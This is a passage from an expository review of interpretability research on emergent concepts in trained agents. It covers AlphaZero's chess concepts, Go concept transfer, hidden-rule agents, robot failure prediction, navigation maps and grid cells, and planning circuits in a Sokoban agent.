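AlphaZero's judgements developed in a similar order. McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's expected result from human concepts. Material started to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. When the formula used only differences in the number of each piece, the fitted piece values settled close to those taught to beginners. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games between successive versions before seeing these measurements. He judged that the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step one through a better grasp of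 material, and that the 64,000-step version's main advantage was in king safety.

This agreement makes it less likely that the probes found information irrelevant to play, but it does not replace intervention. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation, and that a probe may have found something that merely accompanies the human concept. The chess concepts therefore meet the decoding and control conditions but not the intervention condition. The probes also worked on positions from human games, although AlphaZero had trained only on games against itself, which is some evidence of transfer.

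### What a list of human concepts leaves out

Because probes find only labelled properties, these results could make AlphaZero's concepts look more human than they are. If AlphaZero divided chess up in its own way, human concepts that overlapped with its categories would still score fairly well, and a researcher could mistake the overlap for a match. McGrath and colleagues recognise this risk, and in one of their own results, a probe for Stockfish's evaluation found something close to that evaluation but not identical to it. Among the positions where the probe was most wrong, Black's queen could be captured in all twelve of the extreme cases where it favoured White more than Stockfish did. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search handles them, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them itself.

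They also tried a method that needs no labels, non-negative matrix factorisation, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few recurring parts. It gave 36 parts per layer, or 720 in all. One part in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most parts in the later layers remain unexplained.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, set out to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They used AlphaZero's own search in place of human labels. From any position, the search explores many lines of play and prefers one. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, it should be more present along that line than along a worse one. They therefore looked for a direction v in the activations that solves

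minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the better and worse lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most entries at zero. An all-zero v would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice there has to be a gap between the two sides. Reversing the inequality finds what a plan avoids, such as losing a piece. Many directions can separate a single pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues added worse lines that branch off at later moves, each of which rules out more directions.

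The concepts then had to pass two filters, teachability and novelty. A concept was teachable if another AI agent that lacked it got better at such positions after training on examples of it. To test novelty, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and kept only directions with information specific to AlphaZero's games. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), reports that AlphaZero's games spanned more independent dimensions than human games in two late layers, but fewer in the raw input. The extra dimensions therefore do not come simply from more varied positions. "Novel" here means that human games rarely produce these activations in AlphaZero, so a player may still have had the idea.

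In one example, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the underlying concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, though they find it hard to name without oversimplifying.

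The method only partly answers the objection. The researchers didn't choose the concepts in advance, but they did assume that a concept is a linear direction, that it leads to a plan, and that another agent can learn it from examples. They would miss anything in AlphaZero that doesn't fit all three assumptions.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

In the final test, four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, first tried to solve positions built around the discovered concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions and tried to solve new ones. Schut and colleagues reported in 2023 that all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching. In 2025 they wrote more cautiously that the results "suggest an improvement".

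That caution is right, because if teaching had no effect and each player's second score was equally likely to be higher or lower than the first, all four would still improve one time in sixteen. The study also had no group that solved the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice or an easier second set could explain some of the gain. The players might also have learned a general lesson, such as "look for a quiet move that seems wrong", which would help them find many of AlphaZero's moves even if they hadn't grasped any particular concept. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves for unrelated concepts would help separate these explanations.

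The study shows that experts at this level could make sense of the examples. Their comments indicated that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, which would be surprising if the method had grouped positions at random. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero on selected positions, so it doesn't show whether the experts became better players.

Schut and colleagues tested whether another agent could learn AlphaZero's new concepts from examples. This is a demanding test, because examples chosen with a random direction did not help the other agent. It also shows a kind of transfer, though from one agent to another and not to situations new to AlphaZero. But it shows only that the examples have something learnable in common. Schut and colleagues also tested the effect of strengthening concepts in the activations, but they ran that test on concepts that humans had already labelled.

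### Do different Go players share concepts?

If concepts come from the game rather than from accidents of training, separately trained agents should arrive at similar ones. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) looked for similar concepts in three agents that play Go on a small seven-by-seven board. Two used reinforcement learning, one with the PPO algorithm and the other with DQN. The third learned by imitating GnuGo, a conventional Go program.

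Each agent's network condenses a position into 128 numbers. Pravetz used these numbers to group positions into 64 clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and trained a new policy for each agent that sees only which cluster the current position falls in. Pravetz added the clusters as a module, but their contents depend on what the agent had learned.

Replacing the cluster with a different one changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the new policy has no other input, so the cluster was almost certain to matter. The test also counted any change of move, rather than only changes predicted from the cluster's meaning. One particular cluster came up in 15.4% of positions, and playing random moves in those positions cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Doing the same for the most common cluster cut it only to 90.6%. Some clusters evidently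 matter much more than others, but it is unclear what any of them represents.

To compare agents, Pravetz paired each cluster in one agent with a cluster in another, choosing the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, and carried the policy across without retraining. Policies moved to the DQN agent won 69.5% of games against GnuGo when they came from the PPO agent and 76.4% when they came from the imitator. The other four transfers won between 0% and 49.8%, while a random player wins 3.5%. Pravetz concludes that strategic knowledge moves between agents through their concepts. A comparison of ways to pair the clusters, for the transfer from PPO to DQN, makes this hard to accept:

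| How the clusters were paired | Win rate against GnuGo |
|---|---|
| By their arbitrary numbering | 9.2% |
| At random | 48.4% on average, from 0% to 96% |
| By highest total similarity | 68.8% |
| All with the same cluster | 97.2% |

In the last row, the policy cannot respond to the board, yet it wins almost every game. The imitator's own clustered policy also put every position into one cluster, and it won 98% of its games. An agent can apparently beat GnuGo on this board without using the board position, so a high win rate is poor evidence of shared concepts. The paired clusters also barely resembled each other, with similarities of 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Pravetz reports all of these problems, and that the method did no better than random play on the video game Breakout. Whether separately trained Go players share concepts remains an open question.

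### Agents that infer a hidden rule

Unlike chess and Go, where everything relevant is on the board, the Game of Hidden Rules requires an agent to work out a rule it never sees. The agent sorts nine coloured shapes into four buckets, and the rule determines whether each move is accepted. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules that never put the same shape in the same bucket, so one rejected move is enough to reveal which one applies. Triangles, for example, go in bucket 3 under one rule and bucket 2 under the other.

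Tan and colleagues trained a small transformer first on moves from a scripted program and then with reinforcement learning. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so it could adapt only by using the record of earlier moves in its input. It often tried a move that fit one rule and switched to the other rule if the game rejected that move.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations and kept the features that, when active, correctly indicated the shape or bucket of the chosen move at least 80% of the time. At least one such feature was active on 78.5% of the relevant decisions for the four shapes and on 100% for the four buckets. But when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because different features made different mistakes. They describe the groups as detecting the buckets but not separating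 them.

One feature was active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that succeeded about half the time. Another was active when the agent correctly put squares in bucket 2, which only the other rule allows. These features fit a strategy of testing one rule and then switching, but the reported scores cover the chosen shape and bucket, not the hidden rule. The agent's activations should contain its choice of bucket anyway, because that choice is its output. Tan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder partly to reconstruct the agent's preferences among moves, which favours features of this kind. They met the decoding condition on held-out decisions, but they did not test a third rule or change any features to see whether the agent would switch rules.

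### Robot policies that are about to fail

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to find features in vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. They have a practical reason to look inside these models, because they want to predict when a robot will fail.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran the robot-control model OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated household tasks. It succeeded 51.6% of the time. To find when a failure became unavoidable, they restored saved moments from the simulation and let the robot try again from there. Before that point, a predictor based on sparse features had a 0.71 probability of ranking a run that would fail above one that would succeed, where chance is 0.5. A predictor based on the unprocessed activations scored 0.65, but with only 95 test runs,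 the difference is too small to show that it was worse. The warnings were hard to use in practice. At one alarm setting, the sparse-feature predictor caught 88% of failures in time but also raised the alarm on 64% of successful runs. At a stricter setting, it caught 33% of failures and raised the alarm on 14% of successful runs.

One feature was strongly active mostly in failures, which made up 29 of its top 30 runs. It tended to be active when the robot had stalled near an object. It might not be a concept of failure, because the tasks differed greatly in difficulty and a predictor could do well partly by recognising a hard task. Success rates ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to at least 80% for putting a book in a caddy. The feature was active across four tasks, so it is probably not just a label for one of them, but Rogers and colleagues did not intervene on it.

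In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) listed concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "arm going down next", and named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active. They then checked the names on runs they had not used to choose them. Many names remained accurate from new starting positions and on a new task, while individual neurons and random directions yielded no reliable names.

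They also intervened in OpenVLA by holding a single named feature at a high value, which raised the share of steps on which the arm moved in the named direction from 0–25% to 92–100%. This worked for twelve of the fourteen movement concepts, and random features of the same strength had no such effect. This study comes closest of any in this section to meeting all four conditions. However, the movement concepts are an easy case, because a feature for "arm going down next" may be little more than the command that lowers the arm. A feature for "bowl grasped" would be a better test because it describes the world rather than the next movement.

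The named features detected failures about as well as the full activations did, scoring 0.991 against 0.988 on a second robot model. Rogers and colleagues' 0.71 is on the same scale, but the two studies are not directly comparable because Ahmed and colleagues trained their alarm on the part of each run after things had started to go wrong. Named features can also help explain a failure. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, the robot may have misjudged where the bowl was or decided to close too soon. When the feature for "gripper closing next" is active and the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, the robot more likely decided to close too soon. But the alarm uses only features that match something on the researchers' list, so it would miss a warning sign that isn't on the list.

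## Maps and the concept of space

An agent can find its way around a building without representing the building, as the robot in the twenty-five rooms does by following a wall. To do better, the agent needs some memory of where things are, which can take several forms.

A route memory is a list of moves, such as "east, east, north". It works from one starting room and fails if a door on the way is shut. An egocentric map gives positions relative to the agent, so the dock might be "two rooms east and one north of here", and every entry changes whenever the agent moves. An allocentric map uses a frame that stays put. The dock is in the fourth column and second row wherever the robot happens to be, and only the robot's own position changes. (Whether a record of one's own position is also evidence of a self-model is a separate question.)

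If a robot takes a shortcut through rooms it has never crossed, this is evidence that it has a map, because a list of its past moves wouldn't contain the shortcut. Its behaviour is less useful for showing whether the map is centred on the robot or fixed to its surroundings, because a robot that knows its own position and heading can convert either kind into the other.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

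Wijmans and colleagues made their navigation agents blind to rule out steering by landmarks. The agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. At each step it receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all measured from its starting point. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping within 20 centimetres of it. After about 2 billion steps of training in scans of real buildings, it completed 95.1% of 1,008 trips in 18 new buildings.

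The blind agent's paths were less efficient than those of an agent with a depth camera. It averaged 62.9%, compared with 83.0%, on a score that divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken and counts failures as zero. But a hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored only 46%, even with an oracle telling it which way to turn at each wall. The blind agent was therefore doing more than following walls, although it spent most of its time near one.

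Wijmans and colleagues' main agents followed walls because they did not know the building and had to learn its layout afresh on each trip. When the researchers trained an agent in a single building with one fixed coordinate system, it could store the layout in its weights. It learned nearly perfect paths without following walls, but failed every trip in a new building.

An agent has to notice when it hits a wall in order to follow it, and these agents have no sense of touch. They can infer a collision because a forward step that ends against a wall changes their position less than usual. A linear probe on the agent's memory detected whether the last step had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96%. Wijmans and colleagues call these ten numbers collision-detection neurons. Nobody designed them, but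 the probe results do not show that the agent's wall-following depends on them.

To find out how far back the agent's memory reaches, the researchers rebuilt it at every step from only the most recent observations. Performance improved as they included more steps, up to about 1,000, or 89 metres of walking. The exact figure is uncertain because the agent had never trained with a shortened memory. Agents trained with a limit from the start handled it better, but even with 256 steps, the longest limit that was practical to train, they performed worse than the original agent did with its full memory.

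### A second agent inherits the memory

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether an agent's long memory was just a long list of moves. They let one agent travel from a start to a goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent, which had to make the same trip. The second agent had the same design, senses and reward, and had learned in training to use inherited memories. Its efficiency was 85.0%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%.

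That gain of 22 points overstates how much the memory helped. The researchers also tested second agents that started with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that they had moved along the same path. Both controls scored about 72%, 13 points below the agents given the trained memory. They outscored the first agent partly because the test left out trips on which the first agent had failed. The 13-point gain is still large, and the untrained network's memory helped no more than an empty one, which shows that the gain came from training rather than from simply having a recurrent memory.

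In a sample of 216 of the first agent's trips, 62% included at least one detour that roughly formed a loop, and these loops averaged 101 steps. The second agent tended to skip the loops, which it would have repeated if it had inherited only a list of moves. The inherited memory also worked just as well for the trip back from the goal to the start.

The second agent even crossed ground that the first had not covered. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path averaged 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first one's path, or 0.55 metres on the return trip. Those distances are one or two forward steps, so the typical shortcut was probably a cut corner rather than a new route through the house.

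### What the memory keeps and what it drops

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, limited to areas within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it overlapped the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. In some cases, the agent had walked along one wall and the plan also showed a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The agent had not necessarily inferred the second wall, because the drawing network had learned from many houses what usually lies opposite a wall. The researchers say the network needed this knowledge as well as the agent's memory.

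The maps were selective. The researchers could decode most of the agent's past path from its memory fairly well, with an average error of 1 metre at 100 steps back, compared with 3.2 metres by chance. But the decoder made systematic errors on detours. This fits the agent's training, since its memory has a fixed size and its reward depends only on reaching the goal, so it gains little from recording a dead end in detail after leaving it. The selectivity also changes how to interpret the inheritance test, because the second agent skipped some detours simply as a result of receiving a memory that barely contained them.

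The floor plans are allocentric, and the agent's input supplied their frame of reference, which is fixed at the starting point. Wijmans and colleagues call what the agent remembers a map because it supports shortcuts. They do not claim that it meets O'Keefe and Nadel's stricter 1978 definition of a "cognitive map", which requires an agent to reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it is.

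### Learning that there is a space

The blind agents were given their coordinates. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019), Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz studied how an agent could discover spatial structure from only its motor commands and sensations. They started from an idea of the mathematician Henri Poincaré. If an object moves one metre away, an observer can restore the original view by moving one metre towards it, but no movement will undo a change in the object's colour. On this account, an agent discovers space by learning which changes it can cancel by moving.

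Their agent has a fixed base and a movable sensor. It receives its motor state m, which for an arm would be the joint positions, and a sensory reading s. A network learns to predict the next reading:

ŝₜ₊₁ = P(E(mₜ), E(mₜ₊₁), sₜ)

The encoder E turns each motor state into a short list of numbers, the code h. The predictor P makes its prediction from the codes for the current and next motor states and the current sensor reading. Training penalises only the squared error of this prediction and doesn't refer to the sensor's position.

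The motor state already determines where the sensor is, so showing that h encodes position would prove little. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz instead checked whether nearby positions had nearby codes in h (the topology of space) and whether equal distances between positions became equal distances between codes (its metric). They first fitted the codes to the true positions with a linear regression, to allow for a map that was only stretched or tilted as a whole.

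The result depended on how the agent explored. In a simple grid world, where three motor numbers controlled a sensor's position in two dimensions, they found:

| When the surroundings moved | Topology | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| During every movement of the sensor | Not captured | Not captured |
| Never | Captured | Partly captured |
| Only between pairs of readings | Captured | Captured |

In the first case, the agent cannot learn what its own movements do because something else changes at the same time. Still surroundings remove that problem. Two arm postures that put the sensor in the same place then always give the same reading, so giving them the same code simplifies the network's task. But still surroundings provide little information about distance, since a map with one corner stretched could predict just as well. Once the surroundings shift, the agent encounters the same change of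 view in different parts of its reach. The network can then reuse what it has learned by giving all the movements that produce this change the same displacement in h. The agent could get the same experience by shifting its own base, provided the base stayed still long enough between shifts for the agent to look around.

A simulated three-segment arm with a small camera, in a room full of random objects, gave broadly similar results over 50 runs of each condition, with two differences. The codes captured some of the topology even when the room moved during every transition, because the walls limited what the camera could see from each posture. And when the room stayed still, places that looked alike sometimes received the same code, which distorted the map. The main pattern held when h was increased from 3 to 25 numbers and when the bodies were more complex.

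The spatial arrangement is a by-product, though Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz set up conditions that favoured it. The encoder receives only the motor state, so h cannot depend on the room's contents, and the researchers decided when the room moved. The resulting concept of space is also very basic. It is egocentric, covers the sensor's position in a plane, and contains no objects. The researchers left the step to an allocentric map for future work.

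### The grid-cell dispute

The most contested claims about emergent maps concern a pattern first seen in animals. In the brains of rats and other mammals, place cells are active when the animal is at one or a few locations. Grid cells are active at many locations, which form a regular triangular lattice, usually called hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Neuroscientists link grid cells to path integration, the process of keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements.

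Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 100 recurrent units to output an animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. Training also penalised large input and output weights and high activity. Some units developed grid-like activity patterns, while others responded to walls or were active in parallel bands. The grids were rectangular in square arenas and closer to triangular in hexagonal and triangular ones. In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns in a larger network whose training targets were simulated place cells instead of coordinates. Position was the training target in both studies, so only the grid pattern could be a by-product of training.

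*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* gave an early reason to doubt that path integration naturally produces grid cells, a conclusion many readers drew from these results. Li, Deng and Wang (2020) trained a network much like Banino's and got hexagonal grids only with a low learning rate and a strict cap on the size of each update. With other settings the grids became four-sided. They also found grids in a network that had no memory and worked out its position from single images, so it did no path integration.

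Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete ran a much larger test in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), training more than 11,000 networks with different designs, settings and targets. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres across, but few developed grids, even though the researchers counted any network with at least one grid-like unit. The proportion depends on which settings they included, but they had concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

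The way the target encoded position mattered most. Grids appeared only when each target unit was active near its own location and suppressed in a ring around it, a shape called centre-surround. They did not develop in networks trained to output coordinates, or in networks whose target units were active in a simple bump around one location.

The mathematics of pattern formation explains why. In simplified form, suppose that the similarity between the targets for two positions a distance d apart is a narrow bump minus a wide one:

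f(d) = α_E exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d²/2σ_I²)

The α terms are the bumps' heights and the σ terms their widths, with σ_I larger than σ_E. The strength of each spatial frequency k in this function is, up to a constant,

f̃(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2)

Training favours the frequency at which f̃ is greatest. With the narrow bump alone, that frequency is zero, so activity is uniform and no lattice forms. Subtracting the wide bump removes mainly low frequencies, so the peak can move to a frequency k* above zero, and a pattern that repeats every 2π/k* can grow. Choosing the widths of the two bumps therefore also sets the spacing of the grid.

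The experimental results were consistent with this. Wider targets produced wider grids, and each network learned only one grid spacing, whereas an animal has several. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more like real place cells, with varied sizes and several active locations each, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared. They concluded that such models would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if biologists had not already found them.

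### The defence and the 2026 verdict

The defenders had developed much of this mathematics themselves. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues) uses it to explain when path-integrating networks form hexagonal grids, and why it matters that their units' activity cannot be negative. The same group's reply to the critics, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), argued that grids emerge robustly when the theory predicts them and not otherwise. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) answered that networks almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration. A second response, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona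 and colleagues, 2023), suggested that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

These replies are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests, because both sides accept that the target's shape determines whether a lattice forms. A theory that correctly predicts when a lattice will form is a good theory of the networks, but it doesn't show that the target's shape follows from path integration.

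Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the whole literature and side fully with neither camp. They argue that the brain could simply use the right settings, so they do not regard sensitivity to settings as fatal. They see the centre-surround targets as a more serious problem, because a simple bump fits real place cells better than that shape does. But they conclude that path integration is an essential part of the explanation. In their account, grid cells are the best code for position when the code must support path integration, distinguish positions precisely, and respect biological limits such as low, non-negative activity.

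Removing a demand changes the outcome. Without path integration, a model can still produce hexagonal lattices, but they point in different directions, whereas the lattices in an animal's group of grid cells line up. If precision is measured only by what a linear readout can use, one spacing appears instead of several. And if neurons are plentiful, place cells are the best code whatever the other demands. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned sets of grids are the best solution. One is Dorrell's, so their review is not entirely neutral, but the other comes from Schaeffer's group, the leading critics of the original claim.

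Dorrell and Whittington also report in the review that ordinary recurrent networks trained on path integration can still do it without their grid cells. Units with band-like patterns seem to do the tracking instead. The grid cells in these networks meet the decoding condition for a concept but apparently not the intervention condition. In mice, however, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact did impair path integration.

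These lattices count as by-products, but the designers' choice of target had put a preferred spacing into the training signal. An apparent by-product can therefore come from a design choice that looks like a technical detail. Researchers can test for this by varying the choices that the task does not require.

In later models, such choices are explicit. In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023), Xu, Gao and colleagues obtained hexagonal grids with simple bump-shaped targets by rescaling the network's velocity input so that equal steps in any direction move its activations equally far. This builds in a regularity of distance that Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's agent had to learn. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), grid-like and place-like units appeared together from every random starting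 point. When training hid more of the input or one part of the architecture changed, the grid-like units disappeared but the place-like units remained, so the place-like units seem to be the more robust product of that training.

The blind agents' maps also depend on the designers' choice to make the agents blind. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera, the trained agent's plans overlapped the true ones slightly less than the untrained agent's, at 40.1% against 42.9%. On a second measure, which weighted open and blocked floor equally, the trained agent scored higher, at 61.8% against 53.1%. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that an agent with sight can solve the task in easier ways, and that a map forms when there is no easier way. The sighted agent might also keep a sparser map, such as a record of which places connect, and rely on its camera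 for the rest.

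## Prediction and planning in agents that were not built to plan

An agent can represent its surroundings without using that representation to plan. It represents the present state if its activations carry information about that state, such as which room the agent is in. It predicts the effects of actions if its activations also carry information about what each available action would lead to, including actions it never takes. It plans if it forms a sequence of future actions before taking them, judges the sequence by its predicted results, revises it if necessary, and then acts on it.

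A robot that has learned "in this room, go east" only needs to represent its current room. If it also represents that east leads to the next room and south leads into a wall, it can predict where a move will take it. It plans if it settles on "east, east, south", works out that the last door is shut, and switches to another route before moving.

AlphaZero plans in this sense, but it does so with a search algorithm that its programmers wrote. It is harder to tell whether a model-free agent with no built-in search can learn to plan from reward alone. The most detailed evidence comes from agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

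### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board with walls. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, though this may only become clear many moves later.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with a recurrent network called a DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, and an update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Each layer also sends a summary of the whole board to every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times:

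sₜ,₀ = sₜ₋₁

sₜ,ₙ = f(iₜ, sₜ,ₙ₋₁) for n = 1, 2, 3

Here iₜ is the encoded board, s is the memory, and each run through the layers is a "tick". The memory after the third tick determines the move and carries over to the next step.

The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing, with small penalties for each move and for pushing a box off a target. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels. It was not trained to predict the next board or output a plan, so any plan inside it would be a by-product. The designers made planning easier to develop by giving the network a memory laid out like the board and several steps of computation per move.

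### A prediction for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might represent a plan as arrows on the board. They probed for two concepts at each square: the direction in which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept's true value is up, down, left, right or never, depending on what the agent does in the rest of the episode.

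The smallest probes were linear and saw only one square's 32 numbers. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, accuracy would be misleading. The researchers instead used the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct and R is the share of true cases it finds. Averaging their scores over the five values gives:

| What the probe sees | Agent's next entry | Next box push |
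|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Second layer's memory, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Second layer's memory, 3×3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Giving the memory probes a wider view of the board improves them very little, so the network seems to store each square's prediction at that square. The comparison with probes of the raw board somewhat favors the memory probes, because the memory at one square can include information from anywhere on the board. An untrained network would be a better control. The closest substitute in the study is a series of snapshots from the first 50 million moves of training. Probe scores rose over that period, mostly near the start.

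The researchers also tested whether the agent keeps a list of moves. They trained probes on a whole layer's memory to predict the action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent therefore seems to represent where each box will go but not the order of its moves. Since the arrows don't show which box the agent will push first, they fit the definition of a plan better for a single box than for a whole solution.

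### Plans that improve with extra time

A probe may be able to predict an agent's future moves even if the agent does not plan. If a robot always follows the left-hand wall, for example, a probe might read its future path from its position. To be evidence of planning, the arrows would also have to change in ways that reflect evaluation.

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it fifteen extra ticks. The arrows predicted its later behaviour more accurately as the ticks went by. In individual levels, the researchers saw routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. The agent sometimes dropped a short route that would have blocked a corridor, or reassigned one of two boxes heading for the same target. These examples came from handmade levels chosen to make the process visible, so they don't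 show how often it happens.

A more systematic test used levels with a box beside a target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earned an immediate point but sealed the corridor. If the agent worked backward from the far end, it should have needed more time for longer corridors, and it did. It could solve at least half the levels without any waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed two waiting steps at ten squares and three at fourteen. In the plotted examples, the agent changed its first push once the arrows from the far end had reached the entrance.

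Some of this planning carried over to unfamiliar boards. The agent formed routes on boards with five or six boxes, and even on boards where the agent was missing. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, it found another. It was less reliable when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, switching in three of the five examples shown.

### Making the agent follow another plan

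Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows guide behaviour by steering the agent, which meant adding the probe's direction for a value such as "left" or "never" to the agent's memory for a square. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without steering, the agent took the short route. The researchers then marked the short route "never" and put an arrow on only the first square of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

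| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, so part of the effect may come from just disturbing the short route. But disturbance does not explain how the agent completed the long route from a single arrow. In the examples shown, new arrows appeared along the rest of the long route.

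The researchers also tried to improve the agent's play. Without waiting steps, the agent solved none of 200 corridor levels. Adding an arrow that pointed into the corridor, or one that pushed the near box out of the way, let it solve levels it had failed. This improvement would be unlikely if the arrows merely confused the agent.

### The circuit that builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a DRC builds these routes. They studied another agent with the same design, trained for 2 billion steps, and inspected its 96 channels instead of training probes. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for each square, and a channel is one of those numbers across the whole board.

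They labelled 59 of these as path channels. Twenty hold box movements, ten hold the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. In a "box down" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means the agent will push a box down from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes that will happen from the same square at different times.

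To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps but let it recompute from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference. Rewriting the box-movement channels changed the agent's next action as intended 86.3% of the time, but only 53.2% of the time for the agent-movement channels, which matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

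The network builds a path with kernels, small grids of weights that pass activation between neighbouring squares. Leaving out the LSTM's gates, the update is roughly

new p_d(q) = φ[a·p_d(q) + b·p_d(q − d) + b·p_d(q + d) + c·T_d(q) + e_d(q) − w·R_d(q)]

Here p_d(q) is the activation for pushing a box in direction d from square q, and φ bounds the result. The a term maintains the existing activation. The b terms extend a path in a straight line, forward from the square behind and backward from the square ahead. T adds turns from other directions with a smaller weight, c, so paths tend to continue straight. The term e comes from the board and is positive near boxes and targets but negative at obstacles. R sums the competing directions on the same square, which suppress each other.

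A small puzzle shows how these parts work together. Suppose a box is at a1 and its target is at c3, with open floor around them so that the agent can get behind the box. Each arrow marks a possible push:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | box ↓ → | → | ↓ |
| 2 | ↓ | | ↓ |
| 3 | → | → | target |

1. The board input activates "down" and "right" at the box. It also activates "right" at b3 and "down" at c2, the pushes that would put the box on the target.
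2. The straight-line kernels extend "down" from a1 to a2 and "right" from a1 to b1. Working backward from the target, they extend "right" from b3 to a3 and "down" from c2 to c1.
3. The halves now meet. A box pushed down from a2 arrives at a3, where "right" is already active, and the turn kernels strengthen the join. The same happens at c1, so there are two complete routes.
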